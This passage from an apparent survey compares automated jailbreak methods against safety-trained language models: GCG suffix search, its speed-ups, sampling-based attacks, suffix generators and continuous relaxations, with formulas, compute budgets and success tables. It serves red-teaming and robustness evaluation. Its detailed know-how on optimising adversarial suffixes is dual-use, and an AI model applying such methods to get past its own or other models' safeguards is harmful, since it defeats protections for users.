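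| Success rate | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, prefix matching | 93.3% | 68.7% | – |
| AdvBench, GPT-4o judge | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| Coding requests, prefix matching | 92.7% | 80.6% | – |
| Coding requests, GPT-4o judge | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the attack success rate measured by the judge is about 30 percentage points lower than the rate measured by prefix matching for both smaller models. Prefix matching counts an answer as a success if it avoids every refusal phrase, even if the answer is useless or off topic. Tan and colleagues abandoned prefix matching for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because its reasoning rarely contained the stock refusal phrases.

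The phrase list also varies between papers. *SmoothLLM* lists 13 phrases taken from the original GCG code. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows the same source, but its list is more than twice as long and includes the words "illegal" and "OpenAI". With the longer list, a harmful answer that mentions in passing that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. The rule can therefore understate the attack's success as well as overstate it, though in these results it mostly overstated it.

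Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that the larger models' loss surfaces are more complex and harder to search. Their experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models, because the three models come from three developers who trained them differently, and only the largest generates reasoning before its answer.

Comparisons within one model family are more informative, but their results are mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same kind of safety training. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of HarmBench behaviours against the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 81% against the 3-billion model and 73% against the 7-billion model. Reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as many FLOPs on the largest model as on the smallest, but a forward pass through the largest takes about 14 times as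 many, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any difference in success rate between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (31.8% and 30.2%).

Training can matter as much as size. *Risk Under Pressure* also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. GCG succeeded on 31% of behaviours after the stage in which the model learned from example answers, and on 54% after the last stage. So the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B is probably due in large part to how OpenAI trained it.

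It may also owe something to the search budget. Tan and colleagues chose a small batch and a short run to keep the experiment affordable. They hoped to make up for this with a variant called T-GCG, which sometimes accepts a suffix with a higher loss in order to escape dead ends, but on LLaMA-3.2-1B it did no better than plain GCG according to the GPT-4o judge. Researchers use the name GCG for searches of very different sizes:

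| Settings used by | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Gray Swan AI (nanoGCG defaults) | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| *SECA* | 300 | 32 | 9,600 |
| *Risk Under Pressure* | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |

The largest of these budgets is 200 times the smallest. Tan and colleagues scored about a thirteenth as many candidates as the original paper, so their 4.0% is a lower bound.

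## Where can the token search save compute?

Scoring candidates takes almost all of GCG's compute, which limits where an attacker can save. If one forward pass costs F, a search of T steps with B candidates per step costs about

T · (B + 3) · F

where the 3 covers the forward and backward pass for the gradient. An attacker can lower B, score some candidates with a cheaper model, or get more out of each step so that a smaller T is enough. Two other savings lie outside the formula. The attacker can stop searching early and draw more answers from the model, or train a generator that writes suffixes without a search. Published speed-ups run from 1.5 times to about 800 times, but some papers count seconds per step, others FLOPs for a whole run, and others leave out training.

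### Scoring fewer candidates

The simplest way to save compute is to test fewer token swaps at each step. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with the standard 512 candidates per step, then again with 20 candidates and a shortlist of 4 tokens per position instead of 256. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the time for one suffix fell from 85 minutes to 3, and the success rate fell from 44% to 38%. On Mistral-7B, with the same cut in time, the success rate fell from 92% to 74%. Standard GCG is therefore easy to beat on speed, at least on Llama-2, so a faster method should also be compared with GCG on a small batch.

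Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, kept the 512 candidates but had a much smaller draft model score most of them. Each step of probe sampling runs as follows:

1. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scores all 512 candidates.
2. The target model scores a random 32 of them, called the probe set.
3. The attack compares how the two models rank those 32 and computes an agreement score α between 0 and 1.
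4. It keeps the (1 − α) · 512/8 candidates that GPT-2 ranks highest, and the target model scores those too.
5. The best candidate that the target model has scored becomes the new suffix.

The average α was 0.45, so step 4 keeps about 35 candidates, and the target model scores at most 67 per step. Zhao and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a standard way of adding randomness to a search. All four versions ran for 500 steps.

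| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AdvBench | Success rate | Seconds per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 9.2 | – |
| GCG with annealing | 68% | 2.7 | 3.4 times |
| Probe sampling | 81% | 2.6 | 3.5 times |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 74% | 1.6 | 5.6 times |

The headline speed-up of 5.6 times comes from combining probe sampling with annealing. Annealing alone, which uses no draft model, gives a speed-up of 3.4 times, so adding probe sampling makes the search only 1.7 times faster. On Vicuna, probe sampling alone gave a speed-up of 2.1 times.

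The higher success rate is harder to attribute to the draft model. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, which tends to overstate success. They also ran a version in which the probe set held all 512 candidates. The target model then scores every candidate, so the attack should make the same choices as GCG. But it succeeded on 87% of the validation requests, compared with 66% for GCG, so something other than the filtering must have raised the rate.

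GPT-2 may rank the candidates no better than chance. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average under the formula that Zhao and colleagues print for α, so GPT-2's 0.45 is slightly below chance. If their code uses the ordinary Spearman correlation instead, a random ranking averages 0 and 0.45 is moderate agreement. Their comparison of draft models doesn't settle whether GPT-2's ranking helps. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement (0.61) but the lowest success rate (57%), while Sheared-LLaMA had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest success rate (91%). A high α also makes the attack keep fewer candidates, which may partly explain this pattern. If GPT-2 does no better than chance, probe sampling amounts to GCG with a batch of about 67, and the small-batch results above suggest that such an attack would do well on Llama-2 anyway. Running plain GCG with 67 candidates would show how much the draft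 model adds.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make a small batch sufficient by improving the shortlist. It penalises tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current one, because the gradient's estimate is least reliable for them. In the five-token example, this would push "rain" down the ranking. It also tests the best-ranked swaps instead of sampling at random from the shortlist, and keeps a record of past suffixes so that the search doesn't return to them. The paper claims higher success than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a tenth of the compute.

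### Getting more out of each step

Li and colleagues used their small batch to test two corrections to the gradient, both borrowed from transfer attacks on image classifiers. Attackers there face a similar problem, because they compute the gradient on a surrogate model and it only approximates the target's gradient.

The first correction concerns how gradients pass through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block adds the output of a module R to its own input z:

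z_next = z + R(z)

The gradient passing back through a block therefore has two parts, one that skips the module and one that goes through it. On Llama-2, Li and colleagues found that the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks, and that changes to the prompt affect the loss mainly through the part that skips the module. They therefore halve the part that goes through the module. When they shrank the skipping part instead, the attack stopped working.

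The second correction applies to a single token at a middle layer. It replaces the gradient there with the direction the token's internal vector has moved since the search began, rescaled to the gradient's length. Neither correction adds much compute.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Candidates per step | Minutes per suffix | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 85 | 44% |
| GCG | 20 | 3 | 38% |
| With first correction | 20 | 3 | 62% |
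| With second correction | 20 | 3 | 59% |
| With both | 20 | 3 | 68% |

The drop from 85 minutes to 3 comes from the smaller batch, which plain GCG can also use. The corrections add 30 percentage points at equal time. The gains were 19 points on Mistral-7B and 9 on Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model tested with 160 candidates per step.

A better gradient can help more when the shortlist has 4 tokens than when it has 256, because the shorter list depends far more on the top of the ranking. That may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the *Functional Homotopy* experiments, in which token gradients ranked the vocabulary little better than chance.

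Li and colleagues also repeated their search for universal suffixes ten times. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffixes' success rate ranged from 0.4% to 55.8% with plain GCG and from 35.2% to 86.9% with both corrections. Because results vary this much between runs, a single run of each method is weak evidence of which is better.

Other variants from 2024 change how the suffix is updated but not how the gradient is computed. GCG replaces one token per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to change a whole 20-token suffix. I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024), merges several of the best single swaps into one update. It also starts the search on hard requests from a suffix that worked on an easy one, and changes the target text. Its reported success rates were near 100% on several models, including Llama-2, but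 they can't be attributed to the merging alone because I-GCG makes all three changes at once.

MAGIC, from *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024), uses the gradient to pick positions as well as tokens. It changes only positions where the gradient suggests the current token is raising the loss, and can change several at once. Li, Hao and colleagues claim a speed-up over GCG of up to 1.5 times, with a 74% success rate on Llama-2. MAC, from *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), averages each gradient with those of earlier steps, which smooths out some of the error. Zhang and Wei tested it mainly on Vicuna, a weak target on which plain GCG already succeeds almost every time if it runs long enough.

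### Searching without a gradient

BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models in One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), needs only the model's output probabilities, so it is a grey-box attack. It writes the suffix from left to right. At each step it extends several partial suffixes with tokens drawn from the model's predictions, scores the results by their loss, and keeps the best. Sadasivan and colleagues reported 89% success on Vicuna-7B in under a minute per request, compared with 70% for a gradient-based attack that took over an hour.

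Little of that saving comes from dropping the gradient. *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) measured both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. A BEAST step took 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and a GCG step took 3.3 × 10¹⁴, so each BEAST step used only a third less compute. BEAST also stopped after 40 steps, while GCG ran for 250, so a full BEAST run used about a ninth of the compute. BEAST succeeded on 21% of requests and GCG on 32% when each attack got one answer.

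### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep the gradient but avoid the backward pass. When a model runs forward, each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. They fit a linear map from the hidden state h at a middle layer to the gradient g:

g ≈ A · h + b

They find A and b by running the model forwards and backwards on a set of training prompts, recording each hidden state with its true gradient scaled to length 1, and fitting a linear regression. An embedding-space attack then only has to run the model up to the middle layer and multiply by A, which saves the backward pass and part of the forward pass.

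The linear form has some theoretical support. Ciosek and colleagues prove that, for idealised, infinitely wide networks, the best prediction of the gradient from the hidden state is exactly linear. Even in these networks, the best prediction is an average over the gradients that fit a given hidden state, so it may differ from the gradient of a particular prompt. The proof does not guarantee that the best prediction is linear for real transformers.

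Their main tests change the embeddings directly and need not correspond to any text. The simplest attack takes one step of fixed size ε, using only the sign of each gradient entry:

x ← x + ε · sign(g)

The next table compares exact and predicted gradients on Qwen3-4B, using HarmBench requests that the model refuses in their plain form. The versions with more steps use PGD.

| Steps | Success rate, exact | Success rate, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
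|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With one step, using the predicted gradient raises the number of successful attacks per second by 532%, but the attack succeeds on about half as many requests. Taking more steps nearly triples the exact gradient's success rate but doesn't improve the predicted gradient's. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that prediction errors build up from step to step. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps did raise the predicted gradient's success rate, from 11.6% to 18.7%, but they raised the exact gradient's from 24.5% to 72.1%. On JailbreakBench, no attack with predicted gradients succeeded on any of the 50 test requests for Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, while ten steps with exact gradients succeeded on 30% and 26% of them, respectively.

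Successes per second is a reasonable measure for someone who needs many adversarial examples, for instance to train a more robust model. An evaluator with a fixed list of behaviours wants to know how many of them the model fails on, and the faster attack is worse at measuring this. Fitting the map also takes time. In one setup on Qwen2.5-3B, the method had to attack between 1,280 and 2,113 prompts before the time it saved matched its training time, and the HarmBench test split used has 320 prompts.

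In GCG, there is much less compute to save, since the backward pass accounts for only about 0.4% of a standard step. Yet when Ciosek and colleagues put predicted gradients into GCG, keeping the true loss for choosing among candidates, the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast over 25 steps. Success rates hardly moved on HarmBench:

| HarmBench, 25 steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
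| GCG, exact gradient | 5.0% | 49.4% | 17.2% |
| GCG, predicted gradient | 4.4% | 50.9% | 19.4% |
| Random suffix, no search | not above GCG | 5.9% | 8.1% |

A speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times implies that the gradient took between a third and two-thirds of the running time. This can't be due to FLOPs alone, because removing the backward pass would only halve the compute even with a single candidate per step. A more likely cause is the overhead of running a backward pass on a GPU, which may also be why GCG's steps were so much slower than random swaps in the *Functional Homotopy* experiments. Such a saving depends on the code and the hardware, and may shrink in a better implementation.

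The experiment also needs those random swaps as a baseline. Ciosek and colleagues compare their method with a random suffix and no search, which is a much weaker baseline than GCG with randomly chosen candidates. Without the stronger baseline, it is hard to know how much the predicted gradient contributes and how much comes from testing candidates on the true loss. The method also saved no backward passes at this scale. The HarmBench predictor was trained on 16,640 examples, each with its own exact gradient, while ordinary GCG needs 8,000 backward passes to attack all 320 test prompts for 25 steps.

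### Searching less and sampling more

GCG normally spends its whole budget on one prompt and then draws a single answer. But language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on another try. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

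With p = 2%, one try almost always fails, while 100 tries succeed 87% of the time.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, the later version of the paper that measured BEAST, treat an attack as a budget to divide between the two activities:

Σ ( C_search + nₜ · C_answer ) ≤ budget, summed over steps t

Here nₜ is the number of answers drawn at step t. Standard GCG sets nₜ to 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1. One GCG step takes the same compute as drawing 92 answers of 256 tokens, so nearly all the compute goes to the search. Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. Drawing 100 to 200 answers and searching much less matched a standard run with the least compute. They report success rates up to 37 percentage points higher at equal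 compute, and up to 100 times fewer FLOPs for the same success rate.

The second figure depends heavily on the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier version of the paper reports savings by a factor of 137.5 for GCG, 8.9 for AutoDAN (which evolves prompts from handwritten templates), and 2.7 for PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request). PAIR gains least because it already samples an answer at each of its 20 steps.

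GCG's large saving says more about the baseline than about sampling. The baseline runs for 250 steps, which cost as much as 23,000 answers. Dividing by 137.5 leaves a budget of about 167 answers, less than the price of two GCG steps, so the cheaper attack can hardly have searched at all. Beyer and colleagues also tried repeating the plain request with no attack, and the results bear this out:

| Success rate | Plain request, 1 answer | Plain request, 100 answers | Plain request, 1,000 answers | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers |
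|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 44% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 32% | 45% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 0% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

(Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. The "deeply aligned" model learned to go back to refusing after it has started to agree.)

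On the first two models, asking the plain question 100 times beat a full GCG run scored on one answer, using less than 1/200 of the compute. The claimed saving of two orders of magnitude is therefore correct for GCG when it is scored on only one answer and the model often gives harmful answers without an attack. It doesn't hold for the "deeply aligned" model, where the search finds failures that sampling alone mostly misses. Sampling 1,000 answers to the plain question produced a harmful one for 9% of requests, while sampling 50 answers after a GCG search did so for 37%.

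A fairer baseline would also test its suffix along the way and stop at the first success. The FLOP totals also leave out the judge, which has to read every answer. More answers give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently, a model that never said anything harmful would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge with a low false-positive rate for this reason.

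In their data, the prompts from late in a run were no better than the first one for most attacks, so having more tries accounted for much of the apparent progress. Only GCG consistently improved its prompts, and it did so by making refusals rarer. The answers that weren't refusals hardly became more harmful.

Beyer and colleagues use a loss that maximises the entropy of the answer's first token, rather than one that forces a single agreeable opening. This spreads the probability over many openings, and sampling can then find a harmful answer. After five GCG steps on Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 answers per request found a harmful one for 64% of requests with the entropy loss and 46% with the usual target. Sampling 50 answers to the unmodified request also gave 46%, so five steps towards the usual target had not raised the success rate. By 250 steps the gap was smaller, with 84% for the entropy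 loss and 79% for the usual target, and on the model with circuit breakers the entropy loss did worse, at 7% against 11%.

### Training a generator

An amortised attack does the search in advance. GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that many of the suffixes it discards also work. They collected the successful ones from many runs and trained a language model on them to write suffixes for new requests. They report that this model can produce 200 suffixes for a request in four seconds, with success rates near 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. A request counts as a success if any of its suffixes works, so part of the gain over GCG comes from having more tries, as with sampling.

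*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model, the generator, to write suffixes that read like ordinary text. Training alternates between using the target model's loss to select good suffixes from tokens the generator proposes and training the generator on those suffixes. This doesn't require gradients from the target model. The paper claims that the trained generator writes suffixes about 800 times faster than attacks that run a new search for each request.

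Both claims describe the generator after training. If training costs as much as R separate searches, and a trained generator handles a request for a fraction s of the cost of one search, then the cost per request over N requests, measured in searches, is

R/N + s

With AmpleGCG, R is at least the number of GCG runs that supply its training data. Suppose there are 300 runs (an invented figure), each using the 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs of a standard search. Generating 200 suffixes with a 7-billion-parameter model and drawing one answer to each takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so s is about 1/400 and the first term dominates. The generator would use three times as much compute as running GCG on each of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours. It would save about a quarter of the compute on HarmBench's 410 test behaviours, and about 90% on 3,000 requests.

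The 800-fold speed-up also shrinks once training is counted. If training AdvPrompter took as much compute as 100 searches, there would be no speed-up for 100 requests, a speed-up of about 10 times for 1,000 and about 90 times for 10,000. Standard behaviour sets are too small for savings that large, so an evaluator would have to reuse the generator on other models or on later versions of the same one. That works only if its suffixes transfer, and if a developer retrains a model to resist them, the evaluator has to train the generator again.

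## Can continuous optimisation replace the token search?

A continuous relaxation lets an attacker run ordinary gradient descent on text, and each step takes less than 1% of the compute of a GCG step. The search produces mixtures of tokens that must be converted back into text, which weakens the attack. Several methods limit this weakening enough to compete with GCG, though they need far more steps.

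### Optimising a mixture of tokens

GCG represents each suffix position by a one-hot vector. The relaxation allows any vector x of non-negative weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors form the probability simplex, and the one-hot vectors are its corners. The model receives the weighted mean of the token embeddings:

e = x₁ · e₁ + x₂ · e₂ + … + x_V · e_V

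The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of token v is e_v · g, where e_v is the token's embedding and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embedding e. GCG computes the same derivatives, as *TAO-Attack* describes, but uses them to shortlist replacements of one token with another. A relaxed attack uses them to adjust the weights slightly at every position at once.

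Each step takes one forward and one backward pass on the mixture. Most methods add a forward pass on the rounded suffix to find its true loss. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to four forward passes, compared with 515 for a standard GCG step.

### The discretisation gap

In the earlier five-token example, "tea" has a loss of 4 and "rain" has a loss of 5.5. A mixture of two-thirds "tea" and one-third "rain" has the embedding (1, 0) and a loss of 3.5, the lowest of any mixture of the two. Rounding to the token with the larger weight gives "tea" again and raises the loss back to 4, an increase of 0.5 called the discretisation gap.

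The best mixture is always at least as good as the best suffix, because the simplex includes its own corners. A low loss on a mixture is therefore no evidence that a text with a low loss exists. (Embedding-space attacks accept this and never return to tokens.)

GBDA, the relaxation from 2021, almost always failed on chat models in the original GCG experiments. It gives each token a score φ and computes the weights as

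x = softmax( (φ + noise) / T )

where softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a low temperature T makes one weight dominate. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that a low T sharpens each random draw but doesn't push the underlying probabilities towards a single token. A recent variant called Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), lowers T as the search goes on.

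Hu, Yu and colleagues raise another objection to softmax in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. The derivative with respect to a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so once the weight has fallen close to zero it hardly changes again, even if the token would now be a good choice.

### Keeping the mixture close to real tokens

Geisler and colleagues avoid softmax by adapting PGD from image classifiers. They take a gradient step on the weights and then move to the nearest point on the simplex:

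s = x − α · ∇L(x)

pᵢ = max( sᵢ − ψ, 0 )

α is the step size, and ψ is the number that makes the new weights add up to 1. If ρ entries stay positive, ψ is the sum of those entries minus 1, divided by ρ.

Suppose that a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at some position. The gradient is (0, −1, 1), so more of B would lower the loss and more of C would raise it. With α = 0.4, the update runs as follows:

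1. The gradient step gives (0.5, 0.7, −0.2).
2. Only A and B stay positive, so ψ = (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 2 = 0.1.
3. Subtracting ψ and setting the negative entry to zero gives (0.4, 0.6, 0).

One step has removed C altogether, though a later gradient can bring it back. Removing C is useful because a vector with many zeros is closer to a corner.

A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread by the Gini index, a form of entropy:

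G(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

It is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for (0.4, 0.6, 0). If G is above a target S, the projection pushes p away from c, the even mixture of the k tokens that still have weight:

p ← c + R · (p − c) / ‖p − c‖, with R = √(1 − S − 1/k)

With S = 0.32, c is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and R is 0.42, three times the current distance from c. The result is (0.2, 0.8, 0), which has a Gini index of exactly 0.32. If the push makes a weight negative, the attack repeats the simplex projection. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the brackets in ψ and reverses the test for when to push. The versions here follow the paper's stated purpose.)

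After each step, the attack rounds every position to the token with the largest weight, measures the loss of the resulting suffix and keeps the lowest-loss suffix so far. On one example prompt, the projections reduced the choice from about 65,000 tokens to about 10 per position. Even so, Geisler and colleagues found that many steps could pass before the rounded suffix improved.

Exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) needs no projection of this kind. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a positive factor and divide by the new total z:

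xᵢ ← xᵢ · exp( −η · gᵢ ) / z

In the three-token example, a step size η of 0.69 gives factors of 1, 2 and ½. Multiplying the weights by these factors gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum, 1.2, gives new weights of about (0.42, 0.50, 0.08). B is now the heaviest token, as it was with PGD, but C keeps some weight. Under this update, a positive weight never reaches zero and a tiny one grows slowly. Hu and colleagues see much the same drawback in softmax.

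Because the update doesn't remove tokens, Biswas and colleagues change the loss to favour sharper mixtures. They add a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which is zero only when one token has all the weight. They also add an entropy term that they say promotes sparsity. But its sign in the formula rewards spreading the weight across tokens, and a longer paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), describes it as smoothing the distribution. With both terms, the largest weights rose markedly, probably because of the penalty.

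Biswas and colleagues also prove that plain EGD converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the steps are small. The proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, which uses the Adam optimiser to rescale the steps. It also doesn't bound how much the loss can rise when the solution is rounded to discrete tokens.

Hu and colleagues address the gap most directly. Their method, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), limits how many tokens may have weight at each position. The limit depends on how many of the target's tokens the model currently predicts wrongly:

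S = exp( number of wrong target tokens )

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which hardly restricts the search. With five it is 148, and with one it is 2.7. With none it is 1, so every position holds a single token. After each gradient step, ADC keeps the S largest weights at each position, sets the rest to zero and rescales. When S is 2.7 and the suffix has 20 positions, 14 keep three tokens and 6 keep two. Rounding therefore changes little by the time the attack succeeds on the mixture.

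Fixed limits worked less well than the adaptive one. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of AdvBench requests with the adaptive limit, compared with 29.0% with a fixed limit of one token per position, 62.3% with two, and none with three. A limit of three probably let the search settle on mixtures that stopped working when rounded to single tokens, while a limit of one forced it to round from the start. ADC also depends on momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones. Without it, success on Llama-2 fell to 4.0%.

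### Turning tokens back into text

Rounding produces a list of tokens, but most attackers can only send text, which the model's tokenizer may split into different tokens. For example, if the suffix contains the tokens "sun" and "flower" in a row, the tokenizer may encode them as the single token "sunflower".

The usual check retokenizes only the suffix. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attacks on language models, shows that this misses some token sequences that no text can produce, because the suffix's first or last token can merge with the text next to it. The toolbox retokenizes the whole conversation instead. Over 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing checks, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the existing checks were impossible.

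Some suffixes turn into different tokens when they are decoded to text and tokenized again. GCG can easily check for these and discard them, because it has hundreds of candidates at each step. A relaxed attack has only one rounded suffix per step, so if that suffix fails the check, the step yields nothing usable. The gradient can't steer the search away from such suffixes either, because the tokenizer isn't differentiable. The published algorithms for PGD, EGD and ADC round each position separately and don't include this check, so their success rates may include some suffixes that nobody could type.

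### Reported results against GCG

Geisler and colleagues claim that PGD matches GCG's results up to ten times faster. They tested it on Vicuna 1.3 and two versions of Falcon, all with about 7 billion parameters, using 100 requests. They judged success with a string-matching rule for refusals. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD had succeeded on 87%, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The difference between PGD and GCG is about four requests. The tenfold claim is based mainly on how fast each attack raised the probability of the target text.

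The 60 seconds per request is an average, because PGD attacked requests in batches of 25 and each batch took 25 minutes. This fairly measures throughput for an evaluator with many behaviours to test, but a single request would take longer. In 60 seconds, PGD took about 1,700 steps and GCG only 18. GCG reached 83% in those 18 steps, so Vicuna was too easy a target to separate the methods. The tests didn't include a model with strong safety training, such as Llama-2.

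Hu and colleagues tested ADC and GCG on Llama-2. They ran ADC from 16 random starting points for up to 5,000 steps each, and GCG with its standard settings, stopping each attack at its first success. A variant called ADC+ uses eight starting points and, if they all fail, runs GCG for 100 more steps from the best result. The table gives success rates, as scored by HarmBench's judge, and average minutes per request on 520 AdvBench requests.

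| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.8%, 20.6 min | 96.2%, 11.1 min | 96.5%, 8.2 min |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 99.4%, 3.0 min | 99.8%, 2.3 min | 99.8%, 1.6 min |
| Zephyr-7B | 98.1%, 13.2 min | 99.8%, 7.9 min | 98.8%, 6.1 min |

The large gain on Llama-2 held on HarmBench's standard behaviours, where ADC+ succeeded on 92% and GCG on 34.5%. Against the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, ADC+ succeeded on 26.5% of these behaviours and GCG on none. Some of ADC's advantage may come from the number of tries, since a full ADC run tests up to 80,000 rounded suffixes for success and a GCG run tests 500.

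The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in time, most of which comes from stopping early. Hu and colleagues estimate that a full ADC run uses 93% of GCG's compute and a full ADC+ run uses 67%. They count a backward pass as one forward pass because the attack needs gradients for the input but not for the weights. If a backward pass is instead counted as two, as in the earlier FLOP counts, the figures become 124% and 82%.

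ADC did less well at making the model output an exact harmful string. On Llama-2 it succeeded on 32.6% of strings, compared with 41.3% for GCG and 75.4% for ADC+. Hu and colleagues explain that ADC converges slowly once the loss is low, because its step size is large and fixed. On this task, the relaxation found a good starting point, but the token search was still needed to finish the optimisation.

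Biswas and colleagues compared EGD with GCG and PGD on five 7-billion-parameter models, using 50 requests from each of four behaviour sets. They counted an attack as successful only if two model-based judges both classified it as a success.

| Success rate | GCG | PGD | EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
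| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

All the methods ran for the same number of steps, which gave GCG over a hundred times as much compute as the others. EGD's lead is impressive given that difference, but GCG's success rates look suspiciously low. GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 HarmBench requests (14%) against Vicuna 1.5, while Mazeika and colleagues measured 90% against the same model on HarmBench's standard behaviours. The stricter judging may explain part of the difference. Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of PGD because Geisler and colleagues had not released their code.

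EGD also misses many attacks that would work. In the longer paper, Biswas and colleagues optimised one universal suffix for all 50 JailbreakBench requests, and the suffix worked on 30 of them against Vicuna. Searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded on only 15. So for at least 15 requests, a working suffix existed but the search for that request failed to find one.

### A comparison at equal compute

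An independent test doesn't support the tenfold speed-up. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, also ran 33 published methods as baselines. Each had 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output ten random tokens. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) for the continuous methods and GCG. PEZ is a relaxation from 2023 that rounds the suffix before every forward pass.

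| Average loss | GCG | PGD | ADC | GBDA | PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 11.17 | 11.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 12.15 | 10.86 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 13.36 | 17.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 7.08 | 3.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 11.31 | 12.45 |
| Mean of the five | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 11.01 | 11.21 |

PGD and ADC perform far better than the older relaxations and about as well as GCG on average. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the compute budget would allow roughly 550 standard GCG steps or 70,000 PGD steps. Each PGD step takes about 130 times less compute, but PGD appears to need about 130 times as many steps to match GCG.

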